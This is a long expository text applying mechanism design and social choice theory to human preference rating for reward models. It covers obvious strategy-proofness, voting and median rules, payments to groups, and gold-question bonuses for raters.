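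Adding raters barely improves the accuracy of obviously strategy-proof designs. If Dana can impose "polite", she does so in half of all pairs and is wrong in 30 percent of those, so at least 15 percent of the labels are wrong whatever the later raters think. Continuing the alternating pattern with unlimited equally accurate raters raises accuracy only to about 75.3 percent, and no other proto-dictatorship does better under these assumptions. A majority vote reaches 83.7 percent with five raters and about 92 percent with eleven. Requiring obvious strategy-proofness therefore sacrifices a modest amount of accuracy if a developer can afford three raters per pair, but a large amount if it can afford eleven.

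### Raters who care about other pairs

All of these passes depend on raters caring only about the pair they are judging. Suppose that Omar decides one label alone, while Dana and Ruth decide two others that matter to him just as much. If he is honest, his own label will be right in his view, but the other two may both be wrong. If he lies, his own label will be wrong, but the other two may both be right. The test fails because he could get two good labels by lying and only one by being honest, even though his answer has no effect on the other pairs.

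Bade and Gonczarowski describe the same problem in a pair of auctions, one for a bottle of wine and a later one for a violin. A bidder who wants both may not find it obviously best to keep bidding for the wine, because the best outcome if she drops out, getting the violin for nothing, is better than the worst outcome if she stays in, losing the violin later. They find it hard to justify calling honesty less obvious here than in a single auction, and the same criticism seems to apply equally to raters working on separate pairs.

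Obvious strategy-proofness can be much more restrictive than ordinary strategy-proofness. *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts* (Panda and Pramanik, 2026) studies groups choosing a plan that specifies an outcome for each way an uncertain event might turn out, with at least three outcomes available. Ordinary strategy-proofness lets different people control the plan for different ways the event might turn out, but obvious strategy-proofness requires one person to control the whole plan if the group must also adopt any plan that everyone likes best.

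### Drawing a rater at random

A developer who doesn't want one permanent decider can pick a rater at random for each pair, which gives every rater an equal chance of deciding. But the developer has to make the draw before asking for a judgment.

Suppose all three raters answer, and the developer then picks one of them at random and uses that rater's answer. The table gives the chance that the polite email wins.

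| Dana and Ruth choose | Omar answers "polite" (honest) | Omar answers "curt" |
|---|---|---|
| Both polite | 1 | 2/3 |
| One each | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Both curt | 1/3 | 0 |

Honesty raises the polite email's chance of winning by 1/3 in every row, so the argument for honesty is even stronger than under majority voting, where Omar's answer often makes no difference. Honesty still isn't obviously dominant, because it guarantees the polite email only a 1/3 chance, while a lie could leave it with a 2/3 chance.

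This is already the lenient way to apply the test. Li lets the designer treat a lottery at the end of a mechanism as a result if participants can observe and verify the draw. If the draw is private, chance counts as another rater. The worst result of honesty is then "curt" for certain, and the best result of lying is "polite" for certain. With only two raters and a public draw, honesty would just pass, since both figures would be 1/2.

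If the developer draws Omar first and tells him that his answer will be the label, he is in the same position as a lone rater, and honesty is obviously best. If he isn't told, he must still allow for the possibility that his answer won't count, so honesty is not obviously best.

There is little point in questioning the two raters who weren't drawn. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) models a committee whose members can put effort into learning more before voting, and finds that members without influence never do. Having the two raters answer before Omar would also fail the formal test, because either label could still be chosen regardless of what they said.

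The draw is no more accurate than a single rater, at 70 percent in the example. Its advantage is on questions with no correct answer, such as those a developer might put to a public panel with authority over the system. If 30 percent of a panel prefer curt emails on every pair, a vote of the whole panel never gives them a label they like, while a draw gives them one in about 30 percent of pairs.

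### Discarding disputed pairs

The theorem about proto-dictatorships covers only two outcomes, but developers often allow a third, which is to discard the pair. The agreement rule described earlier, which keeps only unanimous pairs, is obviously strategy-proof for a rater like Omar.

Whether Omar chooses the polite email or the curt one, the developer either marks his choice as better or discards the pair. Suppose he likes a "polite" label best, a discarded pair next and a "curt" label least. The worst he can get by answering honestly is then a discarded pair, which is also the best he can get by lying. So he doesn't have to think about how Dana and Ruth will answer, even though all three answer at once.

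This depends on where he ranks "discard". If he would accept any label rather than lose the pair, perhaps because he wants the system to learn something from it, he should choose "curt" whenever he expects both of the others to. Honesty is then not a dominant strategy, let alone an obviously dominant one. A rater who would most like to discard the pair, because both emails are bad, can't answer honestly unless the screen offers that option. A button that always discards the pair solves this, since pressing it guarantees the outcome that rater wants.

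Without some such limit on preferences, adding a third outcome makes strategy-proofness harder to achieve. Bade and Gonczarowski cite the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which covers rules that never choose an outcome when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. If people may rank three or more outcomes in any order, the only such rule that is even strategy-proof is to let one person decide. If outcomes lie on a scale and everyone prefers those closer to their own favorite, more rules are strategy-proof, but the best known, taking the median, is still not obviously strategy-proof.

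The agreement rule pays for its simplicity in lost data. With three 70-percent raters, it keeps 37 percent of pairs, and 92.7 percent of the labels it keeps are right. From 3,000 ratings, a developer would get:

| Method | Pairs kept | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous pairs only | 370 | 343 | 27 |
| Majority of three | 1,000 | 784 | 216 |
| One rater per pair | 3,000 | 2,100 | 900 |

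Discarding these pairs also biases the dataset, because they are the ones on which raters disagree. The dataset therefore contains little information about questions that divide people, and a rater with unusual views can block a label but can rarely get the one they prefer.

### What a rater can tell from a partial description

Two of Li's theorems explain what passing or failing the test means for the person answering. The first, about people who can't reason case by case, concerns mechanisms that look the same to one participant. Two mechanisms are *indistinguishable* to Omar if they offer him the same questions, answers and possible results, even if those results depend on the other raters in different ways.

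The majority vote has the same partial description as a perverse protocol in which the email with fewer votes wins. In both, Omar faces one question with two answers, and either email may win after either answer. But in the perverse protocol lying is the dominant strategy, because a vote for the polite email makes it lose if Dana and Ruth split and changes nothing otherwise.

By Li's first theorem, a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is dominant in every mechanism that the participant can't distinguish from the real one. Majority voting fails this test because its description also fits the perverse protocol. With a single rater, the description is "choose polite and polite wins; choose curt and curt wins", and no protocol that fits this description can reward a lie.

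One direction of the proof starts from a mechanism in which honesty fails the test, so some bad result can follow the honest answer and some better one can follow the lie. Li then constructs a second mechanism with the same partial description, in which the honest answer always brings the bad result and the lie always brings the better one. A participant who knows only the description can't rule out that they are in the second mechanism.

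Obvious dominance therefore also protects people who misunderstand the rules. In Li's example, a bidder mistakes a second-price auction for one in which the winner pays the third-highest bid, where bidding above one's value can be sensible. A rater who wrongly believes that the developer favors minority opinions would make a similar mistake in a majority vote, but would have no reason to act on that belief when deciding alone.

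### What a developer can promise

The second theorem concerns limited trust rather than limited reasoning. Li imagines a planner who contacts participants privately, one at a time, with a question and a list of acceptable replies. After each reply, the planner either asks another question or announces the outcome. Participants see only their own exchanges and the final outcome, so they may not know whether the others exist.

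Li calls a promise to a participant a *bilateral commitment* if the participant could, at least in some circumstances, catch the planner breaking it. He proves that a planner can carry out a rule using only bilateral commitments exactly when the rule has an obviously strategy-proof mechanism. Carrying out a rule this way requires honesty to be best for each participant, whatever the others do and whatever the planner does within her promises to that participant.

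Omar cannot check a developer's promise to follow the majority. If he chooses the polite email and the curt one wins, Dana and Ruth may both have disagreed with him, or the developer may have ignored all three raters. The surviving designs need only promises that one rater can check against one label.

| Design | Promise to Omar |
|---|---|
| One rater, or a rater drawn first | The email you choose is the one we will mark as better |
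| Veto | If you object to the polite email, we will never mark it as better |
| Unanimous pairs only | We will never mark as better an email that you rejected |

A participant in Li's model can't tell when the planner approached the others, so the planner can't commit to an order of asking. Similarly, Omar can't tell from one pair whether the developer drew his name fairly. Neither limit affects his reason to be honest once he knows that his answer decides the result, but a public panel might well want proof that the draw was fair.

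Li also requires the planner to keep all of her promises at once. Otherwise she could promise everyone an outcome that doesn't depend on their answers, so that nobody has a reason to lie, and then use the answers however she liked. For example, a developer could tell raters that a session was only practice and then train on the results.

The theorem's biggest assumption, when applied to rating, is that participants see the outcome. A rater typically submits an answer and moves on to the next pair without learning which email the developer marked as better. If Omar cares about the label, he therefore has to trust the developer, because he can't check even the promise "your answer is the label". Dana, who in her original role cares only about money, can see whether a promised flat payment of $3 arrives, but she couldn't check a bonus for agreeing with people whose answers she never sees.

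A developer can narrow this gap by showing raters the stored label after each pair closes, or by publishing the dataset so raters can look up their own comparisons. Either would let Omar check his stored label, but he still couldn't tell whether the developer later filtered out the pair or used it in training.

Raters could also pool what they know. Grigoryan and Möller (2023), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, start from the same problem, that participants who can't fully see one another's reports may miss a departure from the promised rules. *Auditability in School Choice* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024) measures how many applicants would have to combine their private information to detect such a departure in school admissions. Two are enough under serial dictatorship, in which applicants choose in a fixed order, but some other well-known methods are much harder to check.

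The same measure works for labels, as long as raters can see them. If only one rater was asked, she can expose a false label by herself. Exposing one takes two raters who voted the same way in a majority vote of three, and six in a vote of eleven. Raters who work remotely, perhaps under non-disclosure agreements, may have no way to find one another.

An independent auditor with access to all the answers could check every label instead. Li accepts that obvious strategy-proofness is too demanding when participants are expert strategists and a trusted third party audits the mechanism thoroughly. A developer with such an auditor could keep the majority vote and its 78.4 percent accuracy, as long as the raters trust the auditor and understand why an honest vote can't hurt them.

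## Combining many comparisons into one reward model

Each labeled pair is one of many used to train a reward model, which then scores responses to prompts that no rater has seen. Omar had nothing more to consider once the polite email was labeled, but Ruth cares how the trained system behaves, so she also has to consider how her answer about one email affects everything else the system writes.

### How one answer reaches other prompts

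Most theory on this question assumes a *linear* reward model. A list of numbers called *features* describes each response, and the model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the features are courtesy and brevity, with values (1, 0) for the polite email and (0, 1) for the curt one. With weights of 2 on courtesy and 1 on brevity, the emails score 2 and 1, as in the earlier example.

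A vote changes the weights, not just the two scores. One step of training adds

step size × (1 − probability of the recorded choice) × (features of the chosen response − features of the rejected one).

If Ruth votes for the curt email, the middle term is 0.73 and the last is (−1, 1). With a step size of 0.1, the weight on courtesy falls by 0.073 and the weight on brevity rises by 0.073. Suppose another user then asks for a recipe, and the system could write a long version or an equally courteous one that scores one unit higher on brevity. Ruth's vote on the email raises the short recipe's score by 0.073 relative to the long one's.

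Real reward models use thousands of unnamed features, so she couldn't do this sum in practice. She could still correctly guess that voting for curt emails tends to make the system curter.

### A profitable lie with two raters

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Thomas Kleine Buening et al., NeurIPS 2025) gives a small example of such a lie. In it, each rater values a response by applying their own true weights to its features.

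| Response | Features | Value to rater 1, weights (1, 0) | Value to rater 2, weights (0, 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| B | (3/4, 0) | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

The training method estimates both raters' weights from their comparisons and picks the response with the highest total estimated value. If both raters are honest, it picks A. But if rater 1 answers as though her weights were (1, −1), A appears to be worth nothing to her, and the totals become 1/2 for A and 3/4 for B. The method then picks B, which raises her true value from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers rater 2's to zero.

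Rater 1 never states any weights, so she misreports them through her choices. She is indifferent to the second feature, so if she were honest, she would choose at random between two responses that differ only in that feature. To imitate weights of (1, −1), she rejects the response with one more unit of the feature 73 percent of the time. Limiting how strong a preference any rater can express won't stop her. If she scales her false weights down to (0.71, −0.71), about the same overall size as her true ones, B still wins by 0.53 to 0.50.

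The same lie works against a method designed to protect the worst-off rater. If rater 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2) instead, response A is worth 1/2 to each rater, while B is worth 3/4 to rater 1 and 3/8 to rater 2. A method that maximises the lower value therefore picks A. When rater 1 claims weights of (1, −1), A's lower value appears to be zero, so the method switches to B.

A single rater's lie can also hurt the others far more than it helps her. In a version of another example from Buening and colleagues, nine raters each put a weight of 1 on the first feature, and a tenth cares only about the second. Response A has about one unit of the first feature. Response B has a hundredth of a unit of the second, plus very slightly more than one unit of a third feature that nobody cares about. If everyone answers honestly, A wins with a total of about 9. If the tenth rater claims a weight of 9 on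 the third feature, B wins. She gains 0.01, and the other nine lose about 1 each.

Here she does need to claim a preference nine times as strong as anyone else's. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a stronger preference means more consistent choices, so she can exaggerate by always choosing the same way. A reward gap of 1 produces the same choice 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 9 does so 99.99 percent of the time. A cap on weights would help in this case.

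### Burying a rival under the Borda count

These methods estimate each rater's preferences separately, while ordinary RLHF pools all the comparisons into one dataset. Buening and colleagues cite a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that this pooling implicitly applies the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. An and Du add that this happens even when developers intend to stay neutral about how to combine opinions.

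When every response has its own score and is compared with every other response equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict exactly as many wins for each response as it actually received, and the response with the most wins gets the highest score. A win over a weak response counts as much as a win over a strong one, which a rater can exploit.

Suppose Ruth and Omar compare four emails. Ruth's true order is brief, polite, formal, rude. Omar's is polite, formal, brief, rude.

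| Email | Omar's points | Ruth's honest points | Honest total | Ruth's false points | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Brief | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Formal | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Rude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Ruth moves the brief email to the top by pretending that the polite one is the worst of the four. She answers truthfully in all three comparisons that involve her favourite and lies in the other three. If Omar does the same and reports polite, rude, formal, brief, the rude email wins with 4 points, although both like it least.

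### When pooled training works like a lottery

Pooling does not always reward lies like Ruth's. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that chooses between two responses with the probabilities its reward model predicts. The paper proves that, over all prompts together, each person fares exactly as well as if the developer drew a rater at random for every prompt and followed that rater's choice. The proof assumes that people's preferences are linear in the model's features and that users send the same mix of prompts as the raters saw.

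This is consistent with the recipe example. Ruth's vote on the emails still changes the recipes, but in a fully fitted model, the total value to her of the changes across all prompts equals what her vote would have been worth on the email prompt alone. If she prefers the polite email, voting for the curt one therefore leaves her worse off overall.

Honesty becomes a dominant strategy only as random noise disappears from the raters' choices. A rater who honestly chooses her favourite 73 percent of the time would gain by choosing it every time. The result also depends on the system varying its answers in line with the raters' votes, which meant setting β at 1 in the earlier email example. With a low β, the system nearly always writes the top-scoring response, as in the two-rater example, and a small change in the scores can switch its responses to many prompts at once. Developers who optimise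 hard against a reward model probably shouldn't rely on this theorem.

Even where it applies, honesty isn't obviously dominant, for the same reason as when a developer drew one of three raters after all of them had answered. The lottery can also serve people badly when a few raters care intensely about something and most mildly prefer the opposite, because it mostly follows the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that it can then achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total. They didn't find this pattern in four real datasets, where the losses were limited. But in the dataset on language model responses, which had 2,387 raters, some people still fared worse under pooled RLHF than they would have with a system that chose at random.

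### The price of exact strategy-proofness

Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any training method that is strategy-proof for every possible set of preferences achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value in the worst case. With a hundred raters, that limit is one percent, and collecting more comparisons doesn't raise it.

The proof reduces training to voting. If a single prompt has many possible responses and each response has its own feature, a rater's weights can express any ranking of them. A strategy-proof training method would then be a strategy-proof voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule must either always follow the same rater or limit its choice to at most two of the responses, whatever the raters report.

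A rule that follows Dana can choose a response that is worthless to everyone else, even when her second choice is nearly as good for her and excellent for them. If the rule can only choose between two fixed responses, the raters may all want a different one.

Lotteries don't solve the problem, because Gibbard also proved that a strategy-proof lottery can only mix rules like these. Suppose Dana, Omar and Ruth each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to that rater and 0 to the other two, and all three share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. Choosing a random rater's favourite gives a total of 1, but the shared second choice would give 2.97. The proof adds so many possible second choices that rules limited to two responses would almost never pick the right one.

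This is a worst case, and raters who largely agree lose little by letting one of them decide. The theorem also applies only when there are at least three responses to choose from. Wojtowicz and colleagues study prompts with two responses each, where other strategy-proof rules exist, including a separate majority vote on every prompt.

### Taking the median of the raters' weights

To do better than 1/k, Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. They call their method the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's recorded choices most probable. It works as follows:

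1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons alone.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the set of weights that the data can't rule out.
3. Pick one set of weights per rater from these ranges and take the median feature by feature. Do this for every possible combination, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each system the developer could train by its average reward under the least favourable of those medians.
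5. Choose the system with the highest such score.

The restriction is that the system must be able to raise or lower the average amount of each feature without affecting the others, so the achievable averages must fill a box. Each feature can then be considered separately, and only the sign of its median weight matters.

Suppose the weights on brevity are 1 for Ruth, 0.2 for Omar and −0.5 for Dana. The median is 0.2, so the system writes as briefly as it can. Ruth gains nothing by claiming a weight of 10, because the median stays at 0.2. If she claimed −1, the median would become −0.5 and the system would write at length. If Omar and Dana had both wanted length, no claim of Ruth's would have made the median positive. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy when the weights are perfectly known.

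Features of real responses often conflict, though, as brevity does with completeness. In the earlier two-rater example, the system could get more of the first feature only by giving up the second. Return to those two responses, A with features (1/2, 1/2) and B with (3/4, 0), and add a third rater:

| Rater | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0.4 |
| Dana | 0.8 | 0.6 |
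| Omar | 2 | 0.6 |
| Median | 1 | 0.6 |

The median weights give A a score of 0.80 and B a score of 0.75, so the system picks A. Ruth prefers B, which is worth 0.75 to her, while A is worth 0.70. If she claims a weight of 2 on the first feature, the median weight for that feature rises to 2. A then scores 1.3 and B scores 1.5, so the system picks B. The median protects against exaggeration only when the features are separate.

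When the box assumption holds, uncertainty about the weights still leaves some room for lies, since an estimate near zero can have the wrong sign. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from a misreport is at most

C × κ × √[(d + log(k/δ)) / n],

where d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons per rater and C an unspecified constant. The factor κ measures how well the pairs shown to this rater cover everything the system might learn to do. It is smaller when they cover it better, and the rater can't influence it, because it depends on the pairs and not on the answers. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

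The strength of this guarantee depends on the number of features. Llama 2 7B, a fairly small language model, represents text with 4,096 numbers at each position. With that many features and 1,000 comparisons per rater, √(d/n) is about 2, which guarantees almost nothing when rewards are themselves about that size. With the 15 features to which Wojtowicz and colleagues reduced their language data, √(d/n) is 0.12, though they don't suggest that 15 features are enough in practice.

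The authors also bound how far the chosen system's average value per rater falls short of the best possible:

C × √[d log(k/δ) / k] + C × k × κ* × √[(d + log(k/δ)) / n],

where κ* is like κ but needs to cover only the best system. The first term shrinks as the developer adds raters, but the second grows. To hold the second steady while doubling the number of raters, each rater has to answer about four times as many comparisons, or eight times as many in total.

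The first term is too optimistic when opinions are lopsided. If 70 percent of raters put a weight of −0.1 on some feature and 30 percent put a weight of 1 on it, the average weight is 0.23, so the best system for the group has as much of the feature as possible. But the median is −0.1, so the method chooses as little as possible, and a larger group with the same split gets the same result. The loss vanishes as the group grows only if the median weight is close to the average.

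### Placing a setting on a scale

For some questions, a developer could ask raters directly where a setting should be instead of using comparisons. Suppose raters are asked how apologetic the system's emails should be, from 0 to 10, and the ideal points are 2 for Ruth, 5 for Omar and 9 for Dana. Their preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each rater has one ideal point and likes a setting less the further it is from that point in either direction.

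The median is 5. Ruth can't pull it down, because reporting 0 leaves it at 5, and reporting anything above 5 moves it further from what she wants. Dana can't pull it up for the same reason, and Omar already has what he wants. Reporting honestly is a dominant strategy for all three.

Honesty still isn't obviously dominant. If Ruth honestly says 2, the others might both say 10, which makes the median 10. If she says 0, they might both say 2, which makes the median the 2 she wants. Bade and Gonczarowski show that asking the raters one at a time can't fix this, since whoever answers first always faces such a comparison.

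Taking the minimum does pass the test if the developer runs it like a rising-price auction. The developer counts up from 0, asking every rater at each number whether to stop, and the first to say yes fixes the setting. Suppose the count reaches 4 and Omar's ideal is 5. He can stop and get 4, or wait and stop at 5, in which case the result will be 4 or 5, so waiting can't hurt him. With these three raters, Ruth ends the count at 2. Counting down from 10 gives the maximum, which passes the test by the same argument.

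Letting the most extreme rater decide is hard to defend, and Bade and Gonczarowski describe a compromise they call a *dictatorship with safeguards against extremism*. One rater chooses freely within a central range but needs other raters' consent to go beyond it, and the further she wants to go, the more of them must agree. Suppose Dana may choose any setting from 3 to 7, Ruth can block settings above 7, and Omar can block settings above 8. Dana wants 9, so she asks to go higher. The count starts at 7, and Ruth immediately stops it there.

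| Rule | Setting | Total distance from the ideal points | Obviously strategy-proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 | 7 | No |
| Minimum | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| Maximum | 9 | 11 | Yes |
| Dana decides, with safeguards | 7 | 9 | Yes |

Bade and Gonczarowski prove that a rule that must adopt any setting everyone considers ideal is obviously strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship with safeguards, a family of rules that includes the minimum and maximum as special cases. Such a rule may also sometimes let raters settle a choice between two neighbouring settings by a proto-dictatorship, the only kind of rule that is obviously strategy-proof for a single pair.

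### Many decisions at once

Choosing a setting on a scale is a single decision, but a trained system makes many, so the problem from the wine and violin example comes up again. Suppose Ruth alone decides pair 1, which is worth 4 to her, and shares the decision on pair 2, which is worth 6. If she is honest, she gets at worst the 4 from pair 1. If she lies about pair 1, she gets at best the 6 from pair 2, so honesty fails the test for obvious strategy-proofness.

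If pair 2 had been worth 3, honesty would have been obviously the best strategy. In general, this requires the pair in front of the rater to matter to her at least as much as all the undecided pairs that other raters can still influence, combined. Hardly any pair in a dataset of 100,000 comparisons could matter that much. A developer could make honesty on pair 1 obvious again by settling pair 2 first and telling her the result, but in a pooled reward model nothing is settled until training ends.

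That verdict is easier to justify for a pooled reward model than for separate pairs, because the rater's answer on one pair affects the result on the other. Suppose a false answer on pair 1 lowers her chance of getting the result she wants on that pair by x and raises her chance on pair 2 by y. She gains if 6y is greater than 4x, and she usually can't tell whether it is.

The theorem by Panda and Pramanik, under which one person must control a whole plan, is the extreme case of this problem. Though they don't draw the analogy, a trained system can be seen as a plan that fixes a style of response for every kind of prompt. Omar might control the style of emails and Ruth the style of recipes. This split is strategy-proof, since neither can do better than choose their favourite style in their own area.

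Suppose Omar values a polite style at 1, a formal one at 0.9 and a curt one at 0, and expects emails and recipes equally often. If he honestly asks for polite emails, Ruth may choose curt recipes, and his average is 0.5. If he asks for formal emails, Ruth may choose polite recipes, and his average is 0.95. Because 0.5 is less than 0.95, he fails the test. In their proof, Panda and Pramanik construct preferences like these for both people, so whichever person first faces a real choice fails the test.

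Many developers would find it natural to let doctors decide how a system answers medical questions and lawyers decide how it answers legal ones. By this theorem, that arrangement isn't obviously strategy-proof if the doctors also care about the legal answers, but it can be if they don't.

### Charging raters for their influence

Since exact guarantees require giving up so much, a designer may prefer to use payments to change raters' incentives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents payments and strategy-proof training as two responses to the problem that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated.

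*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups that share one custom model, such as departments of a company or hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and its own reward model, and the provider trains the shared model to maximize total reported value, minus a penalty for straying from the starting model. Without payments, a group can almost always gain by lying. If it places some value on every possible output but prefers some to others, it can gain by understating the value of the output it likes least, whatever the other groups report.

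Their remedy is a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, which charges each participant for the harm its presence does to the others:

payment = (the others' total if this group had not taken part) − (the others' total with it).

This example leaves the training penalty aside. In the first two-rater case, without rater 1, the method would choose A, which is worth 1/2 to rater 2.

| Rater 1's report | Response chosen | Her value | Her payment | Net |
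|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Misreport | B | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Raters no longer gain by lying. But rater 2, who has been honest, must pay 1/4, because rater 1 would get the better response without her. Hospitals sharing the cost of a model might accept such a charge, but a contract worker would not. A developer could also pay the worker a fixed fee, which wouldn't change the incentives because it doesn't depend on the worker's answers.

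Sun and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with two simulated groups, one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted funny ones, and repeated the test with summaries. A group could overstate its size or exaggerate how far its tastes differed from the other's. Either lie helped the group when there were no payments, but with payments, honest reporting gave it the best result in every case. Because the groups were reward models, the experiment tested the calculated incentives but not whether people would understand them.

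The provider also has to train another model without each group to work out that group's payment, which is feasible for two hospitals but not for a thousand raters. Shorter training runs take less compute and keep the guarantee, but they can produce negative payments. Measurement error matters less, because if the provider's version of each reward model is off by at most ε on any response, a group of w people can gain no more than 2wε by lying about its preferences.

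A rater still has to take most of this on trust. In the example, honesty isn't obviously dominant for rater 1, because an honest report guarantees her only 1/2, while a lie could bring her 3/4 if rater 2 also wanted B. Bade and Gonczarowski found the same problem in auctions with two or more items. No such auction is obviously strategy-proof if it gives each item to whoever values it most and charges losers nothing.

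### Rewarding accuracy with influence

A developer can also reward honest raters with influence. According to Buening and colleagues, Hao and Duan (2024) study a method that takes a weighted average of reports from raters who answer in sequence. The method learns over time which rater is most accurate and adjusts the weights so that reporting honestly is in each rater's interest.

This suits questions whose answers the developer can eventually check, such as whether a dosage was right, but not questions put to a public panel with authority over the system. Buening and colleagues also point out that Hao and Duan's raters try to influence the estimated rewards, not the system trained on them. Ruth cares about the system, so she might answer honestly on dosages for months to build up her weight, then use it to sway the results on the emails.

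### Settling for weaker guarantees

An approximate guarantee, like the one for the median of weights, may be enough if working out a good lie takes more effort than the lie is worth, but the designer has to be able to trust the bound. An and Du describe auction rules that developers train as neural networks, with a penalty on *regret*, the most that a participant could gain by lying. A computer search estimates the regret by looking for the best lie. A weak search underestimates it, so a rule can look safe in training and still reward a participant who finds a better lie. A developer who tests a rating protocol by simulating dishonest raters would run the same risk.

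A designer could also settle for a rule that is *not obviously manipulable*, the standard that majority voting met. Under such a rule, lying improves neither the best nor the worst outcome a rater could get by being honest. The Borda count meets this standard when there are at least three raters and more raters than responses, because a response that all but one rater rank first then always wins. Ruth's trick with the four emails could still work in a larger group, but she would need to know roughly how the others were voting.

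Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2022), in *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules*, apply the standard to rules that depend only on each voter's favourite. They prove that such a rule meets the standard exactly when any voter who can rule out an option with some report also rules it out with every report that names a favourite other than that option. The median of three meets the standard even if preferences aren't single-peaked, because no single rater can rule out any option.

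Taking the minimum of raters' reports is obviously strategy-proof when their preferences are single-peaked, but it can be obviously manipulable when they are not. Suppose a rater likes very short or very thorough answers and hates anything in between, with an ideal length of 9 and a least favourite of 5. If she honestly reports 9, the result could be 5, but if she reports 4, it can't be higher than 4. A developer should therefore find out what raters' preferences look like before choosing this rule.

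Plain averaging can give raters a reason to exaggerate even when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose a developer averages three ratings from 0 to 10, and Ruth's ideal is 2. If she reports 2 and the others both say 10, the average is 7.33, which is 5.33 away from her ideal. If she reports 0, the same two ratings give 6.67, which is 4.67 away. That is her worst case when she reports 0, because if the others both say 0, the result is only 2 away. She can therefore improve her worst case by exaggerating, without knowing anything about the other two ratings. Under a median, exaggerating would not improve her worst case, because if the others both say 10, the result is 10 whatever she reports.

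## Paying raters

Dana cares only about her pay and her time, so the developer has to change how it pays her. Changing how it combines answers won't affect her.

Suppose it pays 10 cents per comparison, and Dana values the time and attention needed to read both responses properly at 4 cents. Some schemes add a bonus of 5 cents. Real rates may be much higher, but only the proportions matter, and multiplying everything by 30 gives roughly the $3 comparison from the earlier example. The verdicts below come from applying Li's definition to these numbers, not from reported results on rating.

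### Flat pay

Once Dana has read the emails, flat pay makes honesty obviously dominant, but only trivially, because lying pays the same, as in the earlier example with $3 for any answer. Before she reads them, her obviously dominant plan is to click without reading, which leaves her 10 cents for certain, while reading leaves her 6 after accounting for her effort.

A bonus that depends only on the answers can't change that conclusion, however large or clever it is. Suppose Dana reads the pair, finds that she prefers the polite email and says so. If she had clicked "polite" without reading, the developer would have received the same answer and, given the same replies from other raters and the same random draws, paid her the same amount. She would also have saved 4 cents. So the best result of clicking without reading is always at least 4 cents better than the worst result of careful work.

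So a designer can require honesty to be obviously optimal only in Dana's report, after she has read the pair. For the reading, the designer can only make effort worthwhile on average. An hourly wage helps, because Dana no longer earns more per hour by clicking faster, but she can still think about something else while being paid.

### Gold questions

A *gold question* is a comparison whose answer the developer has fixed in advance and mixed in with the others. Suppose Dana earns the 5 cent bonus when a comparison turns out to be gold and her answer matches the key. Her pay in cents, leaving effort aside, is then:

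| | Not a gold question | Gold, and the key agrees with her | Gold, and the key disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Misreport | 10 | 10 | 15 |

If the rater is certain that any key would agree with her, she can ignore the last column. Honesty then earns at least 10 cents and lying earns at most 10, so honesty is obviously dominant. If she is only 80 percent sure, she has to consider the last column, where an honest answer might earn 10 cents when a lie would have earned 15. Honesty is then not obviously dominant, even though on a gold question it earns 14 cents on average and lying earns 11.

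On matters of taste, a rater will usually be unsure what the key says, and answering honestly may not even earn her the most on average. If Dana prefers the curt email but thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the key's author preferred the polite one, saying "polite" pays better. By Coyne's distinction, "polite" is the right answer if Dana stands in for the developer, but a misreport if she sits on a panel with authority over the system.

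The bonus also has to cover the cost of careful reading. Suppose careful reading raises Dana's chance of matching the key from 50 to 90 percent. Even if every comparison were gold, she would earn only 2 cents more per comparison on average, half of what the reading costs her. If one comparison in ten is gold, the bonus has to be a dollar to cover that cost. A developer that can't spend more than 10 cents a comparison on average would then have to cut the base pay to one cent, and Dana would earn the rest in occasional one-dollar bonuses.

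Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study contracts of this kind for preference data. In one version of their model, a rater chooses an attentiveness level, on the same scale from 0 to 1 that Cai and Li use for ordinary users. The developer can't observe this level, so it estimates it from *n* gold questions and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a test. (*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) addresses the same twin problems of assessing preference raters and giving them incentives.)

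Adding gold questions makes the result of the test more predictable, but much more slowly than it would if a rater's effort were fixed. A rater who is comfortably above the pass mark can put in less effort and move closer to it, which keeps the result uncertain. Liu and colleagues prove that, under the best contract that gets the effort the developer wants, the variance of the result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 100 to 1,000 reduces it by a factor of about four. The model assumes that raters dislike risky pay, so the developer has to pay them more to make up for the uncertainty.

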